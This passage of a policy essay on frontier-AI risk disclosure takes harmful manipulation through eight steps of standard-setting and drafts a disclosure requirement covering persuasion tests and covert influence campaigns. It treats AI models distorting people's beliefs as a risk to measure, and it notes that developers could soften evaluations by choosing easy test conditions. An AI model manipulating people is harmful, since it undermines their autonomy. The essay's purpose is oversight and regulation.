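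Secrecy also lets a firm hide embarrassing results, so somebody has to compare the public version with the full one. California's advisers want licensed auditors to test models and give the state unredacted findings. But an auditor that depends on developers for work has a reason to avoid criticizing them. CalMatters quotes a METR employee who told a state hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the labs. The advisers suggest that the state consider assigning auditors itself, which would remove some of that pressure.

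### One risk from start to finish

Harmful manipulation is a useful example of the whole process because the standards differ so much in how they treat it. A standard-setter might work through it as follows.

1. *Reader.* The report is for the public and the regulator. Investors would mainly want to know whether manipulation could cost the firm money, which is a narrower question.
2. *Category.* The closest entry in the MIT Repository combines disinformation, surveillance and influence at scale. The standard-setter narrows this to the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour, and puts fraud and accidental errors under other headings.
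3. *Threshold.* Manipulation rarely kills 50 people or destroys $1 billion of property in one incident, so it would fail the state laws' test. The standard-setter instead asks whether a model could influence a large population or people who make high-stakes decisions.
4. *Expert opinion.* Experts in the Delphi study often chose the Repository's broader category as a top concern, but it was not among the five risks with the highest mean severity. This supports a place on the list but not the heaviest duties.
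5. *Reliability.* A second panel might easily change the exact rank. The decision does not depend on it, because the standard-setter is only asking for a disclosure.
6. *Consultation.* Firms may object that weak models can also write propaganda. The standard-setter answers by concentrating on personalised persuasion over repeated conversations, where a more capable model is likely to have an advantage.
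7. *Current disclosure.* Most voluntary frameworks omit manipulation, and OpenAI dropped its persuasion category before returning to the subject under legal pressure. A mandate would therefore add information and make it harder to withdraw.
8. *Form.* Every frontier developer must report on the risk or explain each omission. Most results can be public, but details of how a firm detects covert influence campaigns go only to the regulator.

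The requirement could then read:

> Before releasing a frontier model, the developer shall publish the results of testing whether the model can change people's beliefs or behaviour over repeated conversations. It shall compare the results with those for trained human persuaders and for its previous model, and state the result at which it would restrict the model. It shall also publish the number of covert influence campaigns it found among its users in the past year. A developer that omits any item shall publish its reason and send the regulator supporting evidence.

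A developer could still choose easy conditions, such as a short conversation about a subject on which few people change their minds. An outside evaluator should therefore choose the topics and the length of the conversations. The number of campaigns a developer finds also depends on how hard it looks, so it should describe how its search changed from the year before.

The standard-setter could keep the definition for four years and review the tests annually. It would bring the review forward if a model reached the level at which its developer had promised to restrict it, or if investigators linked a model to election interference. If several years of good tests showed that new models were no more persuasive than old ones, the standard-setter could require a report only every second year.
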